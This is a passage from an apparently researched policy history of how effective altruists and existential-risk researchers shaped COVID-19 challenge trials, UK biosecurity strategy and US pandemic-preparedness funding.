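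In an interview with 80,000 Hours that April, Gregory Lewis, who had medical and public health training, said he thought many effective altruists had been comfortably ahead of most people, especially other non-experts. But he also complained of a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity" around the movement's discussion of the virus. He said it infuriated people with relevant knowledge so much that some wanted to leave. Amateurs were rediscovering basic epidemiology they could have looked up in a textbook, and they confidently attacked British policy over points the government's scientific advisers had considered weeks earlier. The amateurs did better than Lewis on cloth masks, which he doubted. Still, if people who knew more about the subject thought less of the forums, the forums were unlikely to gain standing with specialists.

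### Credit from outside

Some people outside the community gave the forum writers credit. An economist writing for Econlib admitted siding with the calm stock market against the experts in early February, and pointed to a Yudkowsky tweet of 17 February as an example of rationalists taking the threat seriously. Byrne Hobart, who writes about finance and technology, described rationalists as a kind of monastic order that spends its time thinking and passes its observations down to others. He thought their blogs were widely read in technology and the more mathematical parts of finance.

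The most important admirer was Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020. In March 2021 Cummings wrote on Twitter that the rationalists' writing, including Falkovich's post, had helped convince him that Britain needed to change course. Falkovich was astonished, and wrote in *Changing British Minds* (2021) that he had spent four hours on the post, on a whim, and would have written a better one if he had known who was reading.

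Cummings is the best witness to what changed his mind, but many other things could have influenced him in the weeks after the post. In its plan of 3 March, five days after the post, the British government still relied on tracing known cases and accepted that the virus might spread widely. The decisive shift came between 12 and 23 March. By then government advisers had warned of 500,000 deaths, Italy had locked down, and more than 200 British scientists had signed an open letter demanding tougher measures. Cummings was also hearing from physicists and data scientists he knew. In 2020 he told the public that he had warned of pandemics for years, as a House of Commons committee reminded him in May 2021, so he may have been unusually easy to convince.

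The post couldn't have told him what to do in any case. Falkovich recalled that in late February he knew of no better policy than shutting everything down and taking time to think. A year later he was unsure whether he deserved the credit, or whether the lockdown had been right. He compared himself to a monk who had happened to be on duty that day. The praise did not bring him a government job, and he did not want one.

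Someone on the EA Forum pointed out that Cummings read rationalist blogs but probably not prepper forums, whose members may have been just as early to raise the alarm. On this view, the post had an effect because rationalists already had a reader in Downing Street. The pandemic made this existing access more valuable.

### The case for infecting volunteers

1Day Sooner began with a scientific paper. On 31 March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, published a proposal to test COVID-19 vaccines in human challenge trials, which deliberately infect consenting volunteers. At about the same time, Josh Morrison, who had founded Waitlist Zero to support kidney donors, and Sophie Rose, a biology graduate from Stanford, set up a website where people could offer to take part.

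In the final trial of a vaccine, researchers usually give it to thousands of people, give a placebo to thousands more, and wait to see who falls ill in everyday life. This can take many months if the disease is rare locally or a lockdown is keeping people apart. In a challenge trial, researchers expose everyone to the virus on a known day, so a hundred or so volunteers may be enough and results come within weeks. Researchers had long used such trials for influenza and malaria. Supporters argued that, with thousands dying every day, even a short gain in time would save far more people than the trial put at risk.

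Critics objected on ethical grounds that nobody could tell volunteers what they were agreeing to. Doctors had no reliable cure for severe COVID-19, some young people died of it, and its long-term effects were unknown. Supporters answered that society allows people to fight fires and donate kidneys, and that informed adults should be free to take a serious risk for others. Critics also worried that the trials would exploit people who needed the money. A later study of 1Day Sooner's volunteers found that they were more likely than a comparison group to give blood or donate to charity, which makes financial need a less likely motive.

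Other critics doubted that the trials would save any time. Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, who led the American government's medical research on the virus, argued with two colleagues that results from healthy young people might not apply to older people, who most needed protection. In its *Letter Regarding SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Trials* (2020), the American consumer group Public Citizen called the promised speed-up unproven, partly because regulators would first require several slow steps, and added that no vaccine developer it knew of was planning such a trial.

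The critics turned out to be right about speed, at least for the first vaccines. Ordinary trials went quickly because the virus was spreading so widely. Pfizer's began in late July and had a clear result by November. That was partly luck. A challenge trial would have been much more useful if the early vaccines had failed or governments had suppressed the virus.

### Volunteers and lawmakers

More than 38,500 people had signed up on the website by October 2020, and 1Day Sooner's *Mission, Goals & Principles* (2020) gives the eventual number as nearly 40,000. About 2,000 were British. Signing up was not binding, but the response countered the objection that no sensible person would take part.

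Support in Congress came early. On 20 April, 35 members of the House of Representatives asked the health secretary and the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider faster ways of testing vaccines. Bill Foster and Donna Shalala, a former health secretary, led the effort. BioCentury's *Lawmakers urge FDA to expedite COVID-19 vaccine testing, consider challenge trials* counted 33 Democrats and two Republicans among the signatories. The letter (members of the US House of Representatives, 2020) compared the pandemic to a war, in which volunteers have traditionally risked their lives. It mentioned challenge trials only as a possibility, along with measures such as testing several doses at once.

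It is hard to say how much 1Day Sooner contributed to this. The group was only a few weeks old, and the letter did not mention it. *Nir Eyal's research on human challenge trials cited in Congressional letter* (2020), published by Rutgers CPLB, the university centre that Eyal directs, described his paper as the main evidence behind the letter. The campaign may have helped by showing that volunteers existed, but the argument that reached Congress came from academics.

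CenterWatch's *Group urges challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccine but FDA and ethicists balk* reported that an FDA spokesman had responded to the lawmakers with skepticism. In July 1Day Sooner organised an open letter to Collins from 125 scientists and other public figures, including 15 Nobel laureates and Adrian Hill, whose Oxford institute was developing the AstraZeneca vaccine. A copy on the Italian nursing website Infermieristicamente also lists Lipsitch and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writing inspired many effective altruists. In August the American government prepared to manufacture a strain of the virus for possible challenge trials, partly because of this pressure, but it never ran one.

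### The British trial

The British government announced in October 2020 that it would pay for a COVID-19 challenge trial, and the first volunteers took part in March 2021. *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and Kalinova, 2022) describes a study of 36 people aged 18 to 29 who had neither had the disease nor received a vaccine. Staff put drops containing an early strain of the virus into their noses. The dose was very small, at 10 TCID<sub>50</sub>, which is ten times the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it.

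The precautions were elaborate. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, a later paper on the same volunteers, lists heart scans, chest X-rays and blood tests to exclude anyone at higher risk. The volunteers then spent at least 14 days in quarantine and returned for check-ups over the following year. Six were assigned to receive the antiviral drug remdesivir before they could become seriously ill. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that each volunteer had a single room at the Royal Free Hospital in London, with air pressure kept low to hold the virus in.

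Two of the 36 volunteers developed antibodies between screening and the start of the trial, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Killingley and colleagues report that 18 of the other 34 (53%) became infected. The amount of virus peaked after about five days. The virus appeared first in the throat but reached much higher levels in the nose. No one became seriously ill.

The trial was therefore safe and scientifically useful, but it tested no vaccine, and millions of people in Britain had already been vaccinated when it began. The researchers wanted to find a dose that would infect people reliably, so that later trials could compare new vaccines and drugs. Even finding such a dose proved difficult once people had some immunity. In a second British trial, researchers gave 36 previously infected volunteers up to 10,000 times the original dose and could not produce a lasting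 infection in any of them.

1Day Sooner can claim only part of the credit for the first trial. According to Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London, who led it, Britain's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned the research group in early 2020 and WHO guidance set the ethical terms (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*). The commissioning must have happened in spring, because the government announced the taskforce only in April. The campaign therefore had a few weeks in which it could have influenced the decision, but British scientists had already infected volunteers with other respiratory viruses and did not need 1Day Sooner to suggest the idea.

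The group probably made the trial easier to defend. It gave ministers many willing volunteers to point to, and journalists some articulate ones to interview. It had less influence on how the trial was run. It had asked the researchers to publish their plans before recruiting anyone, and it was still calling for transparency in late March 2021, after the first volunteers had entered quarantine.

*Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a report from a meeting of specialists, describes the London study as the only challenge trial set up and run during a pandemic. Vaccine researchers have since taken more interest in the method. Singapore has run a COVID-19 challenge study, its first for any disease. At the dengue symposium in 2025, regulators were open to considering challenge data alongside ordinary trials, but they do not yet accept challenge data alone for licensing a dengue vaccine.

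### What became of the campaigners

The group soon received money from the movement. Open Philanthropy's *1Day Sooner* (2020) records a $500,000 grant in May, about two months after the website opened. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, handled the grant himself. Open Philanthropy gave more in November 2020 and later added $2 million, this time from its global health programme, for trials of vaccines against neglected diseases. The group has since campaigned for challenge trials of hepatitis C and tuberculosis vaccines. Its African branch was also to receive $350,000 from Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX, but after the fraud came to light, the group intended to return the money to creditors, according to the EA Forum entry *1Day Sooner*.

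Abie Rohrig, who had volunteered for a trial and worked on the campaign, later wrote *A new day for human challenge trials?* with Eyal (Rohrig and Eyal, 2022), which discussed the London findings and what should follow from them. Morrison stayed with the organisation.

Rose had the clearest policy career. She became a biosecurity fellow at the Johns Hopkins centre, then a disease modeller, and by 2022 was working at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that Open Philanthropy also supports. As its senior biosecurity policy adviser, she gave evidence to Parliament in April 2024. *Engineering biology* (2024), the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's transcript, shows that Martin Rees, a member of the Lords, asked the first question. The other witness was Piers Millett, who had co-written the Oxford estimates of extinction risk. She and Millett both sat on the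 government's new Biosecurity Leadership Council.

Four years after graduating from Stanford and helping to start a website, Rose was advising the British government. The pandemic gave her an opening, and it was unusual for someone her age to have worked on a campaign that attracted tens of thousands of volunteers. But when introducing herself to the committee, she mentioned her degree in epidemiology, her modelling work and her fellowship, and left out 1Day Sooner. The campaign may have helped her get those positions, which then gave her the authority to speak on other subjects. The fellowship and the think tank also belong to the network that Open Philanthropy financed, so her rise is better evidence of standing within that network than of the government rewarding her campaigning.

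### Why one demand got a hearing

1Day Sooner predicted nothing, so it had no better claim to foresight than the forum writers, and the benefit it promised did not arrive in time. Yet it organised a letter signed by Nobel laureates and joined a public argument with the heads of American medical research. The two groups may have fared differently because of what each gave officials to do.

The forum writers' forecasts became less valuable once other people believed them. By the middle of March everyone knew there was a pandemic, and politicians who wanted advice had no particular reason to ask the people who had noticed in February. The campaigners' request to permit challenge trials, however, was still worth discussing in July. The campaigners also named the officials who could grant it, and gave politicians who wanted faster vaccines something to sign.

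The campaign also had little competition. Hundreds of epidemiologists could warn of a pandemic, but hardly anyone else could speak for people volunteering to be infected in a trial. Nelson's twelve proposals were concrete and sensible too, but most already had other advocates, and no single official could have adopted them all.

Morrison and Rose set out to lobby and soon had half a million dollars for it, while Falkovich was writing for his friends and regular readers. If Cummings's account is right, Falkovich's four hours of blogging did more to change policy than the whole campaign, because a lockdown affects everyone and the London trial involved 36 people. That kind of influence depends on reaching someone with power at the right time. In May 2021, six months after leaving office, Cummings told Parliament that Britain should have started challenge trials at the very beginning of the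 pandemic.

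## Existential-risk researchers and the British government

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge wanted Britain to change how it prepares for every kind of disaster. They argued that one senior person should be responsible for the worst risks and that independent experts should check the work. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), the national plan for natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological weapons, includes part of this proposal.

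### Friends in Parliament

Existential-risk researchers already had access to British politicians and officials when COVID-19 arrived. Martin Rees, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, had sat in the House of Lords since 2005. The centre had proposed an all-party parliamentary group on future generations, and Sam Hilton, one of its affiliates, helped run the group once it was set up. Cassidy Nelson of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was meeting officials by February 2020.

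The pandemic gave these people a much better opening. On 15 October 2020 the Lords appointed a committee, led by Lord Arbuthnot, a former chairman of the Commons defence committee, to examine how the government assesses and plans for "disruptive national hazards". Two of its 12 members, Rees and Des Browne, had ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before the first witness appeared. The centre lists Browne, a former defence secretary, as a research affiliate.

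According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. The Cambridge centre's executive director, Catherine Rhodes, spoke about biosecurity, and its programme manager, Simon Beard, spoke about technological risk. Nelson also gave evidence. Committee members could read a confidential version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's ranking of the dangers facing the country, and they spoke privately with ministers twice about how to improve it.

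In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues set out the Cambridge centre's general approach and asked the committee to make sure that official assessments could handle disasters that kill a tenth of humanity or more. They broke such a disaster into three parts: a system that people need in order to survive, a way for the damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. Their advice was mostly about methods, whereas Toby Ord's submission to the committee was closer to a plan and included job titles and a budget.

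### Three lines of defence

Banks commonly manage risk in three layers. The people who take a risk, such as traders, are responsible for keeping it within bounds. A separate department, usually under a chief risk officer, sets limits and checks that the traders respect them. Auditors who belong to neither group then check both. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), which Ord wrote for the Oxford institute, applies this model to the British government. Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, his evidence to the committee, gave the details:

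| Line | Who would do it | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight units inside government departments, for dangers such as pathogens, AI and the failure of the electricity grid | 2 to 6 each | £2.08 million |
| Second | A deputy national security adviser for extreme risks, with an Office for Risk Management | 11 | £1.00 million |
| Third | A National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent of government | 13 | £1.02 million |

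The biosecurity unit would be the largest of the eight, with six staff and £514,000 a year. Ord also wanted about £4.1 million a year for the new adviser to spend on initial improvements, which brought the total to £8.26 million.

Most of Ord's evidence that the existing system did not work came from COVID-19. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza at or near the top of its risks since 2009. But the government's public risk register had said that other new infectious diseases might kill up to 100 people, and the influenza plan made no provision for a lockdown. Nobody outside the responsible department had the job of checking whether such a plan was adequate. Ord also warned in his submission that a government that responded by preparing only for pandemics would repeat the mistake of preparing too narrowly, because the next catastrophe might be a solar storm or a nuclear accident.

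Ord added that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million and that some 20 experts had expressed interest in working for the new bodies. This made the plan cheaper and easier to start. It also meant that the people most worried about extreme risks could have supplied the argument for an auditor, part of its money and some of its staff, which would have left it less independent of them than of ministers.

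### The requests in *Future Proof*

In June 2021 Ord published a longer list of requests with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that Sophie Rose later joined. The centre says its inspirations include existential-risk research and some of the ideas of effective altruism. Its leaders had both worked in government, Mercer in the office of the international development secretary and Dannreuther as a consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Ord had advised the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's Office.

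Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, made four requests on biosecurity, written with Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett of the Oxford institute:

- one body responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat, ideally a national centre (£1 million a year)
- a £3 million prize for software that turns metagenomic data from patients into results a doctor can use
- a Biosecurity Leadership Council of officials, scientists and companies, and a liaison officer between biologists and the security services (£1 million a year)
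- screening of all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens, and regulation of the machines that make DNA

The second request had the most direct link to COVID-19. Metagenomic sequencing, which can detect unknown germs, cost about £100 per patient. Ord and his co-authors argued that sequencing would have shown at once that the new virus was a relative of SARS. They preferred a prize to ordinary grants because a prize attracts many teams, and each team tends to overrate its chance of winning and so spends more on research.

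The rest of the report covered AI, research funding and general risk management. It kept the three lines of defence, but proposed a Chief Risk Officer instead of a deputy national security adviser. The report acknowledged that the new bodies might become cut off from the departments they were supposed to improve, and proposed an oversight committee to connect them. It also considered giving the third line to the National Audit Office, which already examines public spending, but said that the office lacked expertise in extreme risks. The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement listed greater caution about gain-of-function research first among the recommendations.

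Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) recommended *Future Proof* to leaders around the world. Rees and Browne both endorsed the report while their own committee was still taking evidence on the same subject, so the committee's later agreement with parts of it is weak evidence that Ord had persuaded neutral judges.

The authors joined a discussion of biosecurity that had already begun. Another parliamentary committee had called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020. The government had declined in March 2021 but had promised to review its 2018 Biological Security Strategy.

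### The committee's report and the government's answer

The Lords committee reported in December 2021 that the pandemic had shown Britain's risk management to be "deficient and too inflexible". It found that officials neglected unlikely disasters with severe effects, and it criticised their secrecy. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk pointed out that two of the recommendations, a Chief Risk Officer and a longer time horizon for the risk assessment, had appeared in recent work by its own staff and the Oxford institute. However, most of the 30 recommendations concerned matters the existential-risk researchers had said little about, such as local emergency planning, volunteers, insurance and reservoirs.

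The committee also changed Ord's design by proposing that the Chief Risk Officer run an Office for Preparedness and Resilience that would both set standards and audit departments against them. Ord had kept these jobs apart, presumably because whoever sets the standards has some reason to report that they are working. He, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued for the separation again in early 2022 in the centre's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They were pleased that civil servants were already exploring the three-line model. They also quoted unusually direct praise for an existential-risk group from Penny Mordaunt, the minister then responsible for resilience, who had said in 2021 that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of the Oxford institute.

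The government replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers rejected only two proposals outright, neither of which mattered much to the existential-risk researchers. They agreed in principle that oversight should be stronger, but put off a decision on the Chief Risk Officer until other reviews, including the public inquiry into COVID-19, had finished. They worried that a new post might make the departments that manage each risk less accountable.

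Ord and his allies responded by comparing the Chief Risk Officer to a conductor, who does not play the instruments but makes sure that everyone else does. Departments would still own their risks, but for the first time someone could ask them whether their plans were any good. The government's worry is reasonable if departments pass their problems to the officer. But ministers had no comparable way to catch a plan as poor as the one for influenza, so Ord's argument was stronger.

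The researchers got part of the longer time horizon they wanted. The old assessment covered two years. The committee asked for five, with a separate 15-year assessment for unlikely, long-lasting or especially serious risks. The Cabinet Office agreed to look up to five years ahead where it could, and said that it had worked closely with the committee on the changes. But it thought forecasts of malicious acts were too uncertain beyond two years. It would therefore look only two years ahead for an attack with an engineered pathogen, the danger that had worried Ord's colleagues most.

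The committee had also called the government's failure to carry out its 2018 biological strategy a significant gap in preparedness. The Cabinet Office accepted the committee's recommendation on this point, promised a new strategy in 2022 and said work was under way. The Lords did not debate the report until January 2023. Arbuthnot opened the debate by comparing the old forecast of up to 100 deaths with the actual toll of about 211,000, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that tracks debates.

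### The strategy of June 2023

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, launched the new strategy on 12 June 2023. It aims to make Britain resilient to all kinds of biological threat by 2030 and sets 15 goals, each with a lead department. One minister took charge of it, with a senior official to oversee delivery and a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office. The strategy also provided for an external advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological threats. For biology, the government set up much of the structure that Ord had proposed for extreme risks in general.

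Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) welcomed the strategy on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Cambridge centre in *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*. They described the external board as an audit function in line with *Future Proof*, and listed other commitments that reflected their advice, including the Biosecurity Leadership Council and metagenomic surveillance. They also asked for measurable targets by September 2023.

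Rose and her co-authors were less sure about the money, because they could not tell whether any of it was new. In *Dowden*, the UK Government's press release for the launch, ministers advertised "unprecedented investment" of more than £1.5 billion a year. Governments often add up existing budgets when they announce a strategy, and the figure could easily include laboratories and disease surveillance that Britain would have paid for anyway. Officials later assessed all biosecurity spending in detail, but their progress reports in 2025 and 2026 gave no total to compare with the original claim.

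### What the government had delivered by 2026

Labour won the election of July 2024 and told Parliament that October that it was adopting the previous government's strategy and that the lead minister, the senior official and the Cabinet Office team were in place (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The strategy's survival under a new party is good evidence that it was more than a passing reaction to COVID-19.

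Two UK Government progress reports allow a comparison between the researchers' requests and the results: *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) and *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the second of which covers the year to July 2026. The first request in the table comes from the Lords committee and the second from *Future Proof*. The others are in *Future Proof*, and some are also in the committee's report.

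| Request | Position in July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new biological strategy with a way to track progress | Strategy in force, with public progress reports | Adopted |
| A Biosecurity Leadership Council | Active since 2023 under a new name; no mention of the liaison officer | Adopted |
| One body responsible for all biological threats | A minister, a senior official and a coordination unit, but no single centre of experts | Partly adopted |
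| A prize to speed up metagenomics in hospitals | No such prize, but 18 NHS sites are setting up the service | Partly adopted |
| Screening of all DNA orders | Voluntary guidance | Partly adopted |
| A longer view in the national risk assessment | Up to five years for some risks, as agreed in 2022 | Partly adopted |
| Independent experts to audit the government's work | External board promised in 2023; the progress reports mention only the government's own scientific advisers | Partly adopted, on paper |
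| A Chief Risk Officer for all extreme risks | Decision deferred in 2022; no such post in the strategy | Not adopted |

The practical work has gone well. Fourteen departments and agencies now use the Biothreats Radar, which gathers information on outbreaks from official and public sources and was still a prototype in May 2025. Officials relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026. In the hospital programme, metagenomic tests gave a diagnosis in seven hours on average, while standard tests took two to three days. The programme has 18 sites, well short of the government's upper target of 30. Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal for a pandemic, involved thousands of people, including ministers, ambulance crews and other first responders.

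The government also announced more than £1.8 billion for a network of biosecurity laboratories. These are largely buildings for existing agencies, whereas the national centre that the Oxford institute proposed was to be a small group of strategists. Carrying out the whole biosecurity section of *Future Proof* would have cost about £5 million in the first year.

Independent scrutiny has done worst. The scientists who advise the senior official and the lead minister are the chief scientific advisers of government departments. They may be frank in private, but they work for the organisations whose plans they assess. An external board may exist without appearing in the reports, since the government says it cannot disclose all of its work on biological security. The renamed council, now the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, does include outsiders. But Lord Vallance, the science minister,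 chairs it, so it can give useful advice but can hardly audit the government.

Health security researchers Richard Sullivan and Gemma Bowsher assessed the strategy mostly favourably in King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides*. They thought delivery had largely matched ambition despite the change of government and a weak economy. But they found that the strategy relied too readily on technology, with too little attention to how frightened or misinformed people behave, and was vague about how departments would work together. The first criticism also applies to *Future Proof*, whose biosecurity requests include almost nothing about public behaviour.

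### How much credit the researchers deserve

Many people could claim some credit for this strategy. Rose and her co-authors contributed through an open call for evidence and then a series of discussions with the Cabinet Office team. In a letter on the UK Parliament's website, Dowden said that the strategy addressed recommendations from the two House of Commons committees that had questioned Dominic Cummings about the pandemic. In the official statement most relevant to the Lords committee, the Cabinet Office gave it little more credit, saying in 2022 that it had identified many of the same improvements through its own reviews.

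Ministers had also promised a review before *Future Proof* came out, so the researchers can't claim to have caused the strategy.

The researchers have a better claim to some of its contents. Ord and colleagues wrote in *Future Proof* that metagenomic sequencing "has the potential to identify new, unexpected pathogens in the first few" cases, which could save months. In his foreword to the 2025 progress report, the minister Pat McFadden used the same 12 words about it and ended the sentence in almost the same way. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever drafted the foreword had probably read *Future Proof* or something based on it, though both texts could have borrowed from an older one.

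The council is another good candidate. *Future Proof* had called for a body with almost exactly the council's original name, although Ord and his co-authors had modelled it on an existing government council for synthetic biology. Rose and Millett both became members. The council then recommended the voluntary guidance on DNA orders, a weaker version of another request in *Future Proof*. Other members may have wanted the same policy, but the British case offers no clearer path from advice to adoption.

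COVID-19 affected when the government acted more than what the researchers proposed. Rose and her co-authors trace their proposal for a forum of outside experts to evidence they gave a parliamentary inquiry in 2019. After 2020, ministers had a reason to act on biological risks but not on solar storms or AI accidents, and the proposal for a Chief Risk Officer to cover every extreme risk was not adopted. Ord had warned the government against preparing only for the last disaster. It did prepare for laboratory accidents and biological weapons as well as natural outbreaks, but it built its strongest new structure around the kind of risk that had just occurred.

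### After the Oxford institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, before most of these results. By its own account, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The freeze on hiring and fundraising was already in place when Mordaunt praised the institute in 2021, and any standing the pandemic had brought it in government did not prevent its closure.

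Much of the institute's influence on British biosecurity policy had already moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. In 2021 Nelson helped to lead the institute's biosecurity group while sitting on the centre's board, and by June 2023 she was working for the centre. Rose wrote the centre's response to the strategy and spoke for the centre in Parliament. With $5.1 million from Open Philanthropy, the centre could also keep staff on this work after the institute closed.

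It is less clear who has taken over the institute's research. Two of the main proposals in *Future Proof* began as Oxford working papers, Ord's on the three lines of defence and Lewis's on a national biosecurity centre. The think tank inherited contacts and at least one senior researcher, but it mainly works to persuade officials. The Cambridge centre is the most likely source of new ideas, and three of the six people who wrote the 2023 response worked there.

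## The campaign for federal pandemic money in the United States

Ord and his colleagues asked the British government for new posts and a few million pounds, but campaigners in Washington wanted tens of billions of dollars. They had reason to hope for the money in 2021, because Democrats controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and a billionaire from the effective altruist movement was paying for lobbying. The White House asked for the money, but Congress refused nearly all of it.

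### The Apollo Program for Biodefense

The plan behind the campaign came from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. *The Case for a Pandemic Moonshot*, an article in The New Atlantis by its co-chair and its director, describes the commission as a private organisation founded in 2014 to assess the country's defences. In 2021 its chairs were Joe Lieberman, a former senator, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. Tom Daschle, who had played the Senate majority leader in Clade X, was also a member.

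In January 2021, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published *The Apollo Program for Biodefense*, which proposed an effort on the scale of the Moon landings to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. It listed 15 technologies to develop. Scientists would prepare vaccine candidates in advance for representative viruses from different families, much as CEPI now plans to do. Every household would receive rapid tests within days of a new pathogen's discovery. The list also included sequencing, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and buildings that stop germs from spreading. The commission put the cost of the most ambitious version at about $10 billion a year, and the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at more than $16 trillion.

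*Notes on Apollo report on biodefense*, an EA Forum post, points out that effective altruists helped to write the plan. The commission thanked Jacob Swett for leading the work. Swett later founded Blueprint Biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy supports. Cassidy Nelson of the Future of Humanity Institute helped to gather information, and Jason Matheny and Tara O'Toole gave advice. The commission thanked its donors without naming them, but Open Philanthropy funded it a few years later. Lieberman, Ridge and Daschle could get the attention of policymakers in Washington without the movement's help, but the movement contributed some of the research and probably some of the ideas.

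### From $30 billion to $2.7 billion

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The commission's Apollo Program | About $10 billion a year |
| March 2021 | First White House proposal | $30 billion |
| September 2021 | Full White House plan | $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, with $15 billion at first |
| Autumn 2021 | House of Representatives package | About $10 billion, including $3 billion specifically for preparedness |
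| March 2022 | President's budget for 2023 | $88.2 billion over five years |
| March 2024 | President's budget for 2025 | $20 billion |

The first $30 billion was part of the American Jobs Plan, President Biden's $2.25 trillion proposal for public investment. In September Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, presented a much larger preparedness plan, which the White House compared to the Apollo programme. Slow Boring's *We need to try harder to prevent the next pandemic*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias, describes this plan as similar to the commission's in its recommendations and ambition. For instance, the White House wanted $24.2 billion to create vaccines for each virus family. But Lander said the White House would initially ask Congress for only about $15 billion, half of the spring request.

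By late 2021 the package in the House contained about $10 billion. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* divides this into $7 billion for general public health, such as hiring and new computer systems for health departments, and $3 billion for work aimed more directly at the next pandemic. The $3 billion included $1.3 billion for BARDA, the agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies.

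*Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts only $2.7 billion for pandemic preparedness in the same package. Yglesias also used $2.7 billion and wrote that roughly half of it was for modernising the CDC's laboratories. That half and BARDA's $1.3 billion add up to about $2.7 billion, so apparently The Hill rounded this amount up to $3 billion, and the lower count leaves out the $7 billion for general public health.

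The fairer number depends on what one thinks went wrong in 2020. Anita Cicero, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins centre, told The Hill that the $7 billion was good news because state and local health departments had been underfunded for decades. She objected to the small sum for vaccines, tests and treatments, and said the country needed both these and stronger health departments. The narrower count is the better measure of the Apollo Program's success, since the commission had asked mainly for new technology.

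By that count, Congress had cut the White House's first request for pandemic money by 91%. Even with the $7 billion included, the cut was two thirds. Climate programmes in the same package had lost only 11%, from $617 billion to $550 billion. Slow Boring points out that cutting both by 14.5% would have saved the same amount and left almost $26 billion for pandemics.

The House passed the package in November 2021. It failed in the evenly divided Senate a month later, when the Democrat Joe Manchin refused to vote for it. In August 2022 Manchin supported a smaller law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which included about $370 billion for energy and climate but nothing for the pandemic plan.

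### Guarding Against Pandemics

Gabe Bankman-Fried worked as a trader and then as a congressional aide before he founded Guarding Against Pandemics, the most prominent group lobbying for the money. His older brother Sam, who had become a major donor to effective altruist causes, funded it. Sam owned much of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and as of July 2021 he was the richest person in the world under 30, according to Lee Harris of The American Prospect. Gabe told Harris that he approached donations as a trader, looking for good bets that others had missed.

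The group quickly gained access to the Senate's leadership. In the summer of 2021, when the $30 billion was at risk of being cut to $5 billion, Gabe Bankman-Fried met Chuck Schumer, the majority leader. Bankman-Fried would not discuss the conversation afterwards, but he told The Hill that lawmakers generally called the money a great idea and then would not commit to it (*Schumer pressed on pandemic preparedness funding in meeting with advocate*).

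This access is poor evidence that groups gained standing by warning of a pandemic early. Guarding Against Pandemics was founded after the outbreak and had no record of earlier warnings. It had a donor who might give a great deal to Democratic campaigns, which is usually enough to get a meeting. The Bankman-Frieds could raise the subject with Schumer because of their cryptocurrency money, though COVID-19 had made it timely.

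The group also used polling to argue that the funding was popular. Gabe Bankman-Fried and Winter cited a July survey in *Voters Support Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*, a memo for the progressive polling organisation Data for Progress. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, organised a letter in which 20 Democrats asked for the full $30 billion. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey signed it, but Bernie Sanders did not, although he chaired the Senate Budget Committee and had called for pandemic spending as early as 2005.

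After most of the money was gone, the campaigners made a smaller request, also unsuccessful, for another $2.5 billion for BARDA. "We're not asking for much," Sean McElwee of Data for Progress told The Hill, pointing out that the whole bill came to $1.75 trillion.

### Why the money was easy to cut

Voters may have approved of the spending, but hardly any demanded it. Harris contrasted it with benefits for older people, which the lobby group AARP would fight to protect. Nobody would lose a service if the pandemic money disappeared, and politicians would find it hard to claim credit for preventing an outbreak. Torres thought the issue had too little organised advocacy and was less "sexy" than climate change.

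People involved in the negotiations later gave a similar explanation. A former senior official who had worked between the White House and Congress said privately that the administration could not fight effectively for something that constituents were not asking for. Gabe Bankman-Fried told a conference in Washington in 2022 that Democratic leaders had asked members of Congress for their top three priorities, to find out what they could safely cut. He said that few members, if any, named pandemic preparedness. Each account relies on one person's memory of what he heard, but the two are consistent with each other and with what happened to the money.

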